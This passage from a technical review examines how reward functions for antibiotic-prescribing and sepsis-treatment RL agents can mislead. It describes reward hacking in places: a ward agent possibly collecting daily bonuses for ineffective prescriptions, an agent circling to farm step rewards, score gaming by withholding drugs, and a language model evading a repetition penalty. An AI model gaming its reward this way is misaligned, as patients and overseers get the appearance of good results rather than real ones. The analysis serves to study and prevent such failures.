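| Mean reward | −152.83 | −79.22 |

The differences in resistance and in cures are each more than twice the typical variation between episodes. As Lee and Liu note, this variation comes from chance events on the ward under one trained policy, and a second training run might have produced a different policy.

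The agent lowered resistance while using the broad-spectrum drug, Drug 2, more often than random prescribing did. This would be surprising in a real hospital, but it follows from the simulation's kill rates, since only Drug 2 reduces the number of resistant bacteria.

The kill rates also make random prescribing easy to beat. A third of its prescriptions are for Drug 1, under which resistant bacteria multiply faster than under any other treatment. Lee and Liu also tested two fixed rules, both of which use Drug 1. A severity-based rule gives Drug 0 to mild cases, Drug 1 to moderate cases and Drug 2 to severe cases. A restriction rule bans Drug 2, giving Drug 1 to severe cases and Drug 0 to everyone else. The policies trained at the three other values of η all produced less resistance and more cures, on average, than random prescribing and both rules. A harder test would be a rule that gives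 Drug 0 to mild cases and Drug 2 to all others, because if this rule matched the trained agent, training would have added little.

Lee and Liu tested sensitivity to transmission and mutation with only ten episodes for each of six changes. The cure rate stayed between 45% and 51%. With unchanged settings, ten episodes gave a resistant fraction of 46.88%, compared with 48.24% for the same policy in the main results. That gap of 1.4 percentage points is due to chance, and four of the six changes moved the average resistant fraction by less. The tests also didn't change the reward, so they can't show how much the policy depends on the bonuses.

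### How far the bonuses explain the prescribing

The figures below use the published weights to compare how much each part of the reward is worth. They are based on the guideline profile and, for resistance, the main setting of η = 0.4.

| Event | Points per day |
|---|---|
| A severe patient gets Drug 2 | 15 × 1.9 = +28.5 |
| A moderate patient gets Drug 2 | 5.5 × 1.9 = +10.5 |
| A mild patient gets Drug 2 | −80 × 1.9 = −152 |
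| Drug 2 reduces a mostly susceptible infection | about +1.8 |
| Base cost of Drug 2 | −3.0 × 0.3 = −0.9 |
| Resistance penalty with a ward average of 48% | −3.4 |
| Resistance penalty if all bacteria on the ward are resistant | −14.4 |

For a severe patient, the agent's bonus for choosing Drug 2 is about 16 times its reward for the bacteria the drug removes that day, and about twice the largest possible resistance penalty. Without the bonus, a day of Drug 2 would earn at most about 0.3 points more than a day of Drug 0 for removing bacteria, but lose about 0.9 points more. Only later benefits, such as less spread to other patients, could then justify using Drug 2.

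An agent that maximised only the bonuses would give Drug 2 to every severe and moderate patient and never to a mild one. The trained agent came close, giving Drug 2 to severe patients almost 100% of the time and Drug 0 to mild patients about 97% of the time. Lee and Liu write that it learned this tiered pattern without a fixed rule linking severity to drug, but they acknowledge that the severity-dependent terms in the reward favour the pattern. Setting a reward value for each combination of severity and drug comes close to writing such a rule. They also point out that the simulator halves Drug 2's kill rate in mild cases, which pushes the agent in the same direction.

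*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) repeats the standard advice that a reward should measure outcomes, not prescribe how to achieve them. At least 13 of the 19 papers on self-driving cars that it reviews broke this rule. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

On the ward, the deduction for giving Drug 2 to mild patients is partly redundant, because Drug 0 already kills more bacteria of both kinds in these patients and costs less. But the deduction has a large effect on the scores, because a random prescriber incurs it for about one mild patient in three. It may account for much of the gap in mean reward between the two policies. Lee and Liu do not report the parts of the mean reward separately, so the gap is weak evidence of how well either policy treats patients.

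#### A bonus the agent can collect every day

The agent earns the bonus every day it prescribes Drug 2, whatever the result. No policy can cure a patient who starts with a mostly resistant infection within the episode. If that patient remains classed as severe, 30 days of Drug 2 still earn the agent 855 points before discounting.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of this, which they call reward flooding. A language model wrote the reward for an agent that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting these points and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

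The ward's bonus is less harmful, because Drug 2 is the most effective drug for severe patients. But in the simulation, no drug has any effect on patients with fewer than 10,000 bacteria, so if the bonus also applies to them, the agent can earn 28.5 points a day for a prescription that does nothing. Lee and Liu found that the agent chose Drug 2 more often at low bacterial loads, which they consider consistent with a reward for reducing the load early. The agent could also have been gaming the reward, but this is conjecture. Adding up the bonuses it earned from patients with fewer than 10,000 bacteria would show whether it was.

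#### Did the agent respond to resistance?

For moderate patients, the agent chose Drug 2 in 95.6% of decisions when ward resistance was low and in 50.0% when it was above 35%. Over the whole ward, Drug 2's share fell from about 67% on the first day to about 38% on the last. The agent may have been responding to resistance, but it also observes the date and may have been responding to that. Resistance rises during the episode, so days with high resistance are mostly late days, when the agent has less reason to prevent the spread of bacteria.

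The percentages also include decisions about uninfected patients, whose number changes over the episode, so Lee and Liu present the pattern as a descriptive association. They could separate the explanations by placing the same infected patient on the same day in wards with different levels of resistance and comparing the agent's choices.

### How killing more resistant bacteria can increase the penalty

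The penalty depends on the share of bacteria that are resistant and ignores how many there are. Consider a patient with a moderate or severe infection of 100,000 susceptible and 1,000 resistant bacteria, the starting point for half of the infected patients. Applying the simulator's ten daily updates for two days gives these results:

| Treatment | Susceptible bacteria | Resistant bacteria | Resistant fraction |
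|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 0 | about 2,410 | about 1,270 | 0.35 |
| Drug 1 | about 1,480 | about 1,670 | 0.53 |
| Drug 2 | about 1,150 | about 905 | 0.44 |

Drug 2 leaves fewer bacteria than Drug 0, both susceptible and resistant, so it is better for this patient and leaves fewer resistant bacteria to spread. But it increases the resistance penalty more, because it removes susceptible bacteria even faster than resistant ones. Under all three drugs, the patient now counts as cured and the numbers of bacteria stop changing, so the difference in the resistant fraction lasts until new bacteria arrive.

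In the other half of the initial infections, which are mostly resistant, the fraction starts at 99% and approaches 100% whichever drug the patient gets. In moderate and severe cases, these patients end the episode with over 100 times as many resistant bacteria on Drug 0 as on Drug 2, but each patient's own contribution to the penalty is practically the same. Penalizing the fraction therefore counts against Drug 2 in mostly susceptible infections and doesn't directly reward it in the infections where it helps most.

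Real resistance data has similar problems. *Practice-Level Association between Antibiotic Prescribing and Resistance* compared primary care practices and found that the share of cultures showing resistance was unrelated to how much a practice prescribed. Resistance per 1,000 registered patients did seem to be related to prescribing, but differences in patients or testing policy could explain this. *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* explains how testing policy can distort a percentage. The resistant share looks high if doctors take blood cultures only from the sickest patients or those whose first treatment failed, and it falls if they test everyone. The number of resistant samples per 1,000 patient-days remains correct.

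### What the ward counts as resistance and as a cure

Patients without any bacteria count as having zero resistance, so the average of 48.24% under the trained agent is about what 96 patients with only resistant bacteria and 104 with none would produce. Random prescribing ends with the equivalent of 125 patients with only resistant bacteria, and each episode starts with 20. The average depends heavily on how many patients have picked up any resistant bacteria, even a few. Lee and Liu caution that a lower average could reflect lower resistant fractions within patients, more patients without bacteria, or both, and that it does not necessarily mean fewer resistant bacteria overall.

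No drug can lower a patient's own resistant fraction, because all three kill susceptible bacteria faster than resistant ones. The fraction falls only if the patient picks up susceptible bacteria from someone else. Suppose a patient's only bacteria are 1,000 resistant ones from a contaminated surface, so the resistant fraction is 100%. Contact with another patient then adds 10,000 bacteria, of which 1% are resistant. The fraction falls to 10% and the ward average improves by 0.45 percentage points, although the patient is now more heavily infected and carries 1,100 resistant bacteria instead of 1,000.

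The cure rate can also mislead because the simulator never revokes a cure. Someone who recovers on day 3, catches another infection on day 20 and is still infected on day 30 counts as a success. The rate also covers everyone who was ever infected, so additional infections can raise it if they are easy to cure. In an invented example, one policy cures 20 of 40 infected patients, a rate of 50%. Another cures the same 20 but lets 40 more people catch light infections and cures 30 of them. Its rate is 62.5%, even though twice as many people fell ill and ten more remain uncured.

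Lee and Liu also track an index of ecological pressure, defined as Drug 2 use multiplied by the fitness cost of resistance. They describe it as a simple summary, not a validated measure. Because the fitness cost is constant, the index changes only with Drug 2 use, and on this ward a fall in Drug 2 use can be bad news. The number of patients infected each day and the total number of resistant bacteria would be harder to misread.

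### Why the heaviest penalty came with the most resistance

At η = 3.5, the resistance penalty is almost nine times as large as in the main experiment. The policy trained at this setting almost stopped using Drug 2. It did worse on both resistance and cures than the policies trained at η = 0.2 and 1.5, and it ended with more resistance than the main policy.

*Comparing optimization criteria in antibiotic allocation protocols* (Jamieson-Lane, Friedrich and Blasius, 2022) used mathematical models of hospital treatment and found that criteria aimed mainly at slowing the evolution of resistance worked against patients' health in both the short and the long term. The heavier penalty might therefore have been expected to lead to fewer cures, but on the ward it also failed to curb resistance.

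In simulated early cancer trials, a penalty for toxic reactions worked as intended. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) used PPO to choose doses and compared a reward that subtracted 0.05 for each serious toxic reaction with one that subtracted nothing. Yuan trained five policies for each combination of penalty and learning rate. Trials averaged 6.5 to 7.0 toxic reactions with the penalty, compared with 9.1 to 9.8 without it. The penalised agents also identified the right dose less often, in about 56% of trials instead of 60%. This trade-off matches what the theorem on heavier penalties predicts for exact optimisers.

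#### Longer infections

Lee and Liu's explanation is that severe infections last longer without Drug 2 and so spread more, but the kill rates support this for only some patients. Infections made up mostly of susceptible bacteria fall below 10,000 bacteria after two days on either Drug 0 or Drug 2, so giving up Drug 2 does not prolong them.

When an infection is mostly resistant, by contrast, the choice of drug matters. By day 30, a patient who started with 100,000 resistant bacteria and always got Drug 0 sheds about 350 of them a day onto nearby surfaces, compared with about two under Drug 2. The choice also matters after new infections. A patient who picks up 1,000 resistant bacteria from a surface and then 10,000 from a fully resistant contact has 11,000. In a moderate or severe case, Drug 2 brings that number below 10,000 within two days, but under the other two drugs it grows and the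 patient is never cured.

Abandoning Drug 2 could therefore plausibly cause both more spread and fewer cures, but this doesn't explain why the agent learned that policy. The reward penalised the resulting resistance at an unusually high rate, so training should have steered the agent away from it.

#### The misleading ratio

The use of a fraction could explain why the agent moved away from Drug 2. In patients with mostly susceptible infections, Drug 2 increases the penalty more than Drug 0 does within two days. Its benefits come later, when other patients pick up fewer resistant bacteria. An agent that learns only the early effect will avoid Drug 2, and will avoid it more strongly as η rises.

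The ratio cannot be the whole explanation, however. Lee and Liu judged the final policies by the same fraction that the reward penalises, and the policy with the heaviest penalty did worse even on that measure. An agent that fully accounted for later days would have counted both the early and later rises in the fraction. The agent may have given later days too little weight, or training may not have found the best policy. The fraction may also have been lower for much of the episode and higher only at the end. The reward depends on every day, while the comparison between settings uses day 30.

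#### Who pays the penalty

One patient makes up only 1/200 of the ward average, so the effect of η depends on how the training method assigns the penalty. Suppose the average is 48% and the agent gives a severe patient Drug 2 for two days, leaving a resistant fraction of 0.44 instead of 0.35 with Drug 0. Compared with Drug 0, this raises the ward average by about 0.05 percentage points and, with η at 3.5 and the guideline weights, raises the penalty by 0.06 points a day.

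If the agent's reward for treating this patient includes only the patient's own results and one copy of the ward penalty, the extra penalty adds up to less than 2 points over the remaining 28 days, while the two prescriptions of Drug 2 earn 57 points in bonuses. A well-trained agent would therefore keep prescribing Drug 2 to severe patients, and an even heavier penalty would hardly change that.

If the agent instead receives the sum or average of all 200 patients' rewards, each including the ward penalty, resistance counts 200 times as much relative to the bonus. The same two prescriptions then lower the reward by about 11 points a day, which cancels the bonuses after five days. At η = 0.4, they would lower it by 1.3 points a day, and the episode would end before the bonuses were cancelled. With pooled rewards, raising η from 0.4 to 3.5 could lead the agent to avoid Drug 2, as long as it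 ignored the later spread to other patients. Lee and Liu do not state whether they pooled the rewards.

Pooling also makes learning harder. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) explain that agents learn faster when each gets only its own reward, but they may ignore the harm they do to each other. A pooled reward gives them a reason to cooperate, but it mixes each agent's contribution with everyone else's, and this noise grows with the number of agents. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, a 2026 study of simulated drones, individual rewards led to faster learning and better performance for this reason. On the ward, if the rewards for 200 patients varied independently and by similar amounts, their sum would vary about 14 times (the square root of 200) as much as the reward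 for one patient, making the effect of one prescription hard to detect.

Agents can still learn well from a pooled reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites studies in which agents shared one policy, trained with PPO on a team reward alone, and matched more elaborate methods on tasks from the video game StarCraft.

#### Incomplete training

With only one policy at each value of η, some of the difference may be chance. In Yuan's simulation, five policies trained with the same penalty and learning rate found the right dose in 54% to 58% of trials, a wider range than the limited number of test trials could explain. *CRAX* (2026) compared 3 with 20 training runs on simulated control tasks and found that three were too few to rank the methods. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which the next 17 contradicted.

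The policy at η = 3.5 could have been hurt in particular by two features of its training. It started from the same earlier version as the others, but its reward probably differed most from the one used to train that version. A neural network trained for one goal can lose some of its ability to learn another, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem in PPO. Large penalties can also make the learning signal more erratic and lead to overly cautious policies, according to *CSPO* (2026). Six million steps may not have been enough to overcome these problems, since they amount to only 1,000 episodes if each decision about a patient counts as one step.

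The evaluation may have exaggerated the change as well. During training, the agent picks drugs at random according to its learned probabilities, but during evaluation it always picks the most probable drug. An agent that gives severe patients Drug 2 with 51% probability will prescribe it to them every time in the evaluation, while one with 49% probability may never do so. A small difference between two training runs can therefore look like a complete reversal of policy.

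#### Tests that could separate the explanations

If each prescription carried only one copy of the ward penalty, the agent with the large bonus (η = 3.5) gave up 28.5 points a day for each severe patient and gained almost nothing. Even a poorly trained agent should learn to avoid a loss that large, so pooled rewards seem more likely. The misleading ratio would then have turned the agent against Drug 2, and noisy or incomplete training would have hidden the later spread. This is conjecture, but Lee and Liu have released their code and trained policies, so other researchers can check it.

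The code should show whether the rewards are pooled. The next step would be to score all the trained policies under the heavy penalty, which requires no further training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* explains that when researchers don't report the reward a policy earns, readers can't tell whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from a failure to optimise it. If another policy earns more than the one trained at 3.5, training failed. Otherwise, the reward favours a policy with more resistance on the last day, and breaking the reward down by day and by term would show why.

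Researchers could also let the trained agents choose drugs according to their learned probabilities, to see whether the policy at η = 3.5 still almost stops using Drug 2. The remaining tests need new training, with perhaps 20 runs at each setting. One set of runs could replace the resistant fraction with the number of resistant bacteria, measured on a logarithmic scale so that a few heavily infected patients don't dominate. If the agents then kept using Drug 2 under a heavy penalty, the fraction was probably why they had nearly stopped. Another set could remove the bonuses and deductions for particular drugs, to see whether an agent on this ward learns tiered prescribing without them.

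## Rewards built from hospital records

Designers of a simulated ward have to decide how bacteria respond to each drug. Hospital records contain real responses, but only to the treatments doctors chose. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from such records and cannot test other treatments. Its reward must also be based on what the hospital recorded, which is mostly about individual patients.

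### Learning without trying a drug

Sun and Tang (2025) used a typical set-up in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They took up to 80 hours of records from each intensive-care stay for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each step of a record contains the patient's measurements, the treatment given and the measurements that followed. The agent earns 100 points if the patient survives and none if the patient dies. It estimates how much reward each treatment leads to, but its estimates are poor for treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients. If it picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it will often pick one whose reward it has overestimated. Sun and Tang therefore barred treatments that doctors were very unlikely to have chosen.

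Evaluating the finished policy is just as hard. One common method gives more weight to records in which the doctor acted as the policy would have. With one decision every four hours, an 80-hour record contains 20 decisions. If the doctor's choice matches the policy's 80% of the time at each decision, all 20 match in only about 1% of records. In a database of thousands of patients, only a few dozen may provide direct evidence about the policy.

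Doctors also choose treatments for reasons that affect the outcome. *An optimal antibiotic selection framework for Sepsis patients using Artificial Intelligence* (Wendland, Schenkel-Häger and colleagues, 2024) lists death rates by antibiotic for sepsis patients at a Boston hospital. Within 90 days, 13.8% of those given cefazolin died, compared with 50.3% of those given cefepime. Wendland and colleagues suspect that some of the cefazolin patients did not have severe sepsis, but an agent that relied only on these death rates would give everyone cefazolin. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment in general, because patients who receive more treatment are also more likely to die.

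A recent audit outside infectious disease shows how this can produce a false improvement. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Under the standard reward, based on disability after three months, the learned policy scored 0.0069 points higher than doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the lead to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcomes from their condition before treatment and subtracted the predictions from the reward. The lead shrank to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.291).

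Subtracting a number fixed before treatment lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it cannot change the true difference between two policies. The lead probably shrank because the evaluation had counted pre-existing differences between patients as effects of treatment. Rhee used a separate model to evaluate the policies, and the agents' estimates of the policies' value were 5 to 131 times higher than that model's.

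#### Where the later patients go missing

A prescriber's effect on resistance is even harder to find in these data. Each of Sun and Tang's records ends within 52 hours of the start of sepsis. If an antibiotic contributes to a resistant infection in someone else three months later, that infection appears in the other person's record, and nothing connects it to the earlier prescription.

Researchers could compare resistance between hospitals and periods with different prescribing, but this gives them far less data. Ten years of records from two hospitals may cover thousands of patients but only 80 hospital-quarters for comparing antibiotic use with later resistance. Testing policies, infection control and the mix of patients also change over those years. An agent can therefore learn little from the records about how much its next prescription will add to resistance, even though they show the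 current level.

### Urinary infections, where tests reveal every drug's result

For urinary tract infections, the records show what drugs the patient never took would have done, because laboratories test a urine sample against several antibiotics. In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used 15,806 samples from 13,682 women with uncomplicated infections at two Boston hospitals. They trained policies on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016. Each policy makes one choice per patient, whereas reinforcement learning usually handles a long series of decisions.

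The choice is between two first-line drugs, nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and two broad-spectrum second-line drugs, ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin. The reward is

r = ωY + (1 − ω)(1 − C),

where Y is 1 if the laboratory found the bacteria susceptible to the chosen drug, C is 1 if the drug is second-line, and ω sets the weight on effectiveness. A second-line drug earns more only if its chance of working is higher by more than (1 − ω)/ω. At ω = 0.88, one of the settings the researchers examined, that is 13.6 percentage points. The policy then accepts one more ineffective treatment for about every seven second-line prescriptions it avoids.

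The penalty is necessary, since an earlier method based only on effectiveness chose second-line drugs for almost every patient. With the penalty, the learned policies beat doctors on both measures. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the resistance rates that Boominathan and colleagues report for the test years.

| Policy | Ineffective treatment | Second-line use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
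| Learned policy with second-line use close to doctors' | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Learned policy with little second-line use | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |
| Ciprofloxacin for a random 30.4%, nitrofurantoin for the rest | 9.6% | 30.4% |

Giving everyone nitrofurantoin does almost as well as the learned policy that nearly eliminates second-line drugs. At the higher level of second-line use, the learned policy beats doctors by 3.0 percentage points, and a random mix of two drugs beats them by 2.3. Most of the improvement comes from dropping trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which doctors gave to 32% of these patients although 19.6% of the infections were resistant to it. Tailoring the choice to the patient added about 0.7 points. This small gain is consistent with the models behind some of the policies predicting resistance only modestly better than guessing.

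Boominathan and colleagues also let a policy leave some cases to the doctor, with a small bonus for doing so. When it left 45% of cases to doctors, it reduced ineffective treatment by 2.0 percentage points among the cases it decided. When it left 85%, the reduction was 3.1 points. Across all patients, however, the reduction fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5, because the policy was deciding only 15% of cases. Judging such a system only on the cases it decides would favour one that picks out a few easy improvements and leaves the rest to doctors.

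Boominathan's companion thesis, *Learning Treatment Policies for Empiric Antibiotic Prescription*, limited the policy to fewer than 20 patient features and accounted for several practical constraints. The policy still cut ineffective treatment by 20% and broad-spectrum use by nearly 50% relative to doctors. More recently, *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* applied reinforcement learning to a treatment registry for a stomach infection, aiming to raise the share of patients whose bacteria are eradicated. Eradication reflects the drug's effect in the patient rather than in a laboratory susceptibility test.

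#### Why "broad-spectrum" is a weak stand-in for resistance

The resistance a drug causes depends on its spectrum, how easily bacteria become resistant to it, whether the same change protects them against other drugs, and how much of the drug people already take. The reward for urinary infections replaces all of this with a penalty of 0 or 1. The penalty is the same whether resistance to the drug is rare or common, and whether the patient takes it for three days or fourteen.

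The reward does not penalise prescribing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because it is a first-line drug. Yet one learned policy favoured nitrofurantoin for patients recently treated with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which Boominathan and colleagues note is consistent with the knowledge that exposure to a drug promotes later resistance to it. If nitrofurantoin were unavailable and the prescriber knew only the average resistance rates, the reward at ω = 0.88 would slightly favour trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole over ciprofloxacin, even though treatment would fail in 19.6% of patients instead of 6.4%.

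The label also gives no evidence of what would happen if a hospital gave nearly everyone nitrofurantoin. The test samples came from a period when doctors gave it to about a third of these patients, and the laboratory results stay the same whatever a new policy prescribes. It is mildly reassuring that resistance to nitrofurantoin barely changed between the training and test years, from 11.2% to 11.0%, while its share of prescriptions in the data rose from 15.9% to 34.5%. But these women account for only part of the antibiotic use in their community, and resistance may take longer to change.

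A penalty for each drug would be better than a penalty for each label, if someone could estimate it. The published figures aren't yet a sound basis for doing so, and some would steer an agent towards carbapenems.

### Survival and organ failure in sepsis

Researchers have to rely on what happened to each patient, because no laboratory test shows how a sepsis patient would have fared on another treatment. Survival is the simplest reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an early version that gave 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after sepsis began and −100 if the patient had died. This reward is hard to get wrong, but it arrives only once per patient, long after most of the decisions, so learning needs more data.

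Survival rewards also depend on when survival is measured. In Sun and Tang's version, a patient who is alive when the record ends can count as a survivor. A treatment that delayed death by a day, past the end of the record, would then receive the same reward as a cure. Their experiments used only this reward to compare time-step lengths and did not test for this effect. The problem is much smaller in the 90-day version. Neither version would penalise an agent for giving every patient the broadest combination of antibiotics available.

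To get more frequent feedback, many researchers use the SOFA score, which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. *TECM* (2025) reports that most reinforcement learning for sepsis still bases its reward on such scores or on a small number of patient clusters. If a reward subtracts the SOFA score every day and has no separate penalty for death, a patient who scores 12 on the first day and then dies adds −12 to the total reward, while one who scores 6 for ten days and recovers adds −60. Rewarding changes in the score, or adding a large penalty for death, avoids favoring the early death.

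The score also partly measures treatment, because its circulation component rises with the dose of drugs used to support blood pressure. An agent that controls those drugs could improve the score by withholding them. *medR* (2026) uses a language model to help design rewards and, to prevent this kind of reward hacking, instructs it to exclude measurements that are direct proxies for treatment. The choice of reward can affect the result as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2% depending on the reward, compared with 14.5% for clinicians.

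#### Choosing antibiotics by their predicted SOFA score

Wendland and colleagues used the SOFA score to recommend antibiotics. Their model, OptAB, forecasts each patient's score under vancomycin, ceftriaxone, piperacillin-tazobactam or any pair of them. It recommends the option with the lowest predicted score after 48 hours, within limits meant to protect the kidneys and liver. OptAB does not use reinforcement learning, but its forecast serves the same purpose as a reward.

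For 711 test patients, OptAB predicted that its choices would lower the score at 48 hours by only 0.15 points on average, or 0.22 when side effects were not considered. The largest predicted benefit was about one point, after 18 hours. Picking the lowest of six forecasts would produce an apparent gain even if all six treatments worked equally well, because the lowest forecast is often the one that most underestimates the score. If the forecasts had independent errors of typically 0.12 points, this effect alone would produce a gain of 0.15.

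Wendland and colleagues checked for bias by comparing the forecasts for OptAB's choices with the scores of similar patients who had actually received those drugs. The average differences were 1.5 to 2.0 points. Scores of similar patients on the same treatment differed by even more, so the researchers attribute most of the gap to natural variation. This makes a large bias less likely, but the check is far too coarse to confirm a gain of 0.15. Wendland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the forecasts for treatments patients did not receive, and they call for a prospective clinical study.

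The side-effect limits have clearer practical value. Of 125 patients who received vancomycin and already had or later developed signs of kidney injury, OptAB would have chosen a treatment without vancomycin for 49. Resistance plays a smaller part. OptAB excludes drugs that laboratory tests have already shown to be ineffective, and it recommends scaling back treatment if the SOFA score falls for 48 hours. Neither rule is part of the score, which does not measure the harm a prescription might do to later patients.

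### Rewarding guideline care and avoiding kidney damage

A designer can reward the agent for following medical guidelines instead of waiting for an outcome. *Clinical knowledge-guided deep reinforcement learning for sepsis antibiotic dosing recommendations* (2024) did this by using clinical knowledge about sepsis as the reward for SAI-DQN, a model that chooses combinations of antibiotics and how long to give them. The paper reported a higher average value for the model's decisions than for doctors' decisions, and the model predicted a favourable prognosis for 79.07% of test patients.

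Neither result shows that patients would do better. If the reward includes points for following guidelines, a policy trained on it should score higher than doctors who had other reasons for their choices. A doctor who departs from a guideline because of an allergy, or because an earlier sample grew resistant bacteria, loses points unless the reward includes that exception. The policy could score higher by following the guideline in these cases. The predicted prognosis can't be used to detect this problem, because it comes from the model itself.

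Antibiotic resistance is part of the stated motivation for SAI-DQN, but neither headline figure measures it. A reward based on guidelines can account for resistance indirectly, for example when the guidelines recommend a narrower-spectrum drug once test results arrive. The weight given to resistance then depends on which recommendations the designers include in the reward.

*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026), from South Korea, addresses a different omission, the kidney damage caused by some antibiotics used for sepsis. The model estimates benefit and safety separately for each such drug. It also predicts eight final outcomes, including death, dialysis and septic shock, and warns doctors when a patient's risk passes a threshold. Doctors can therefore see whether a drug is rated low because it is unlikely to help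 or because it is dangerous. If the two estimates were combined into a single score, a large expected benefit could hide a serious risk.

The model ranked patients by risk, scoring 0.852 for death in intensive care, 0.923 for dialysis and 0.843 for septic shock on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model can predict dialysis well from signs of failing kidneys and still be wrong about how much a drug adds to the risk. Doctors often avoid kidney-damaging drugs in patients with weak kidneys, which can make these drugs look safer in the records than they are. Ranking accuracy does not test for this error, though the study also included a sensitivity analysis and statistical validation.

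An agent with this objective could also improve its safety estimate by switching patients to drugs that spare the kidneys but promote more resistance. That may be the right choice for the patient being treated, but the named outcomes all concern that patient, so they would not include the harm to later patients.

### Preferences drawn from discharge summaries

Two patients who both survive sepsis may recover very differently, and a doctor's notes often describe the difference. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used such notes to learn a reward. A language model read the discharge summary of each patient and scored the course of the illness from 1 to 5. The researchers paired patients with different scores and trained a second model to give the better course a higher total reward. If R is the sum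 of the rewards over a patient's record, the model starts from

P(i is better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)].

Pairs with a larger difference in score count more, as do summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. The final data set had 25,370 intensive-care stays, each covering at most 72 hours. The agent chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, not antibiotics. Compared with rewards based on outcomes, the learned reward led to policies associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with similar mortality. These findings also held in an external data set.

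The scale itself can be gamed. It assigns 1 to death after a rapid or potentially preventable decline and 2 to death after a long or largely irreversible one, so a policy could raise the score by turning a quick death into a slow one, without saving anyone. The distinction makes sense for judging whether doctors missed a chance to help, but it is questionable as a reward for an agent to maximise.

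The reward depends on both the patient's condition and the dose, so it may also give credit for low doses that were merely a sign of mild illness. Patients who were never very ill tend to have favorable summaries and to need little treatment. The language model did receive each patient's initial SOFA score as context. Three clinicians also scored 150 summaries to check the language model's reading. Agreement would show that the model reads the notes as clinicians do, but not that the treatments with high rewards caused the good recoveries.

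The same method could score antibiotic choices, and it would capture side effects and slow recoveries that a survival reward misses. It would still miss most resistance, because a discharge summary may show that the patient's own infection was resistant, but not that the treatment contributed to a resistant infection in another patient.

### Language models rewarded for matching a doctor's answer

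Language models can recommend antibiotics in writing, so their designers need a way to score text. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *KRAL*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Its material included hospital guidelines and 710 patient cases, with the doctors' final choice of drugs as the correct answer. During reinforcement learning, the model could search the guidelines before it answered. The two-part reward compared its search terms with reference terms, and its recommendation with a reference that clinicians had verified.

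For the recommendation, the main formula is

R = (1/|P|) Σ max sim(p, t),

where the sum runs over the sentences p in the model's answer, |P| is their number, and the maximum picks the most similar sentence t in the reference. Similarity combines shared words with closeness in meaning. The reward therefore measures how much the answer resembles the reference text. It contains no term for whether the patient recovered or for resistance.

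The average covers only the model's sentences, so it doesn't penalise omissions. Suppose the reference recommends two equally necessary drugs in consecutive sentences. An answer that copies only the first sentence gets full marks, which is more than an answer gets for recommending both drugs in slightly different words. A wrong dose may also lower the score only a little if the rest of the sentence matches. Averaging over the reference sentences as well would penalise omissions, and a separate check of drug names and doses would catch more of the dangerous errors.

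Li and colleagues anticipated one form of reward hacking, in which the model repeats itself to gain reward. They subtract points when a sentence means nearly the same as the one before it. As written, the penalty compares only neighbouring sentences, so a model could avoid it by alternating between two good sentences. They also trained without the penalty to see what it contributed, but they judged the result mainly by the average reward, which would also be high for a model that had learned to game it.

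The separate evaluation checked whether answers contained the right treatment keywords. KRAL passed 80.8% of cases, compared with 53.8% for a model trained only on example answers. Li and colleagues report the test size as 26 cases in one place and about 100 in another. The two percentages match 21 and 14 cases out of 26, a difference of seven. On a set of 56 medical exam questions, the reported gain of 1.8 percentage points equals one question. Li and colleagues describe the evaluation as modest in size and plan audits of more than 10,000 cases.

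KRAL accounts for resistance only through the answers it learns to match. The hospital's guidelines cover resistance patterns, and some test cases involve resistant bacteria, for which the reference answer names drugs that still work. The model can therefore learn to treat a resistant infection correctly. Whether it also learns to prevent new resistant infections depends on how sparingly the doctors in the reference cases prescribed. If they gave a broad-spectrum drug where a narrower one would have worked, the model gets a higher reward for doing the same than for choosing the narrower drug.

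## How clinical and stewardship measures are gamed in practice

Hospitals and insurers already score prescribing, so a designer could build a reward from existing measures. Doctors have worked under some of these measures for two decades, sometimes with money at stake, and researchers have studied how the doctors responded. The table lists six measures a designer might choose. All are proxies that can improve while care stays the same or gets worse.

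| Measure | Definition | What it stands for | How it can improve without better care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic days | Days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, counting each drug separately | How much antibiotic the bacteria encounter | One broad-spectrum drug replaces two narrow-spectrum ones |
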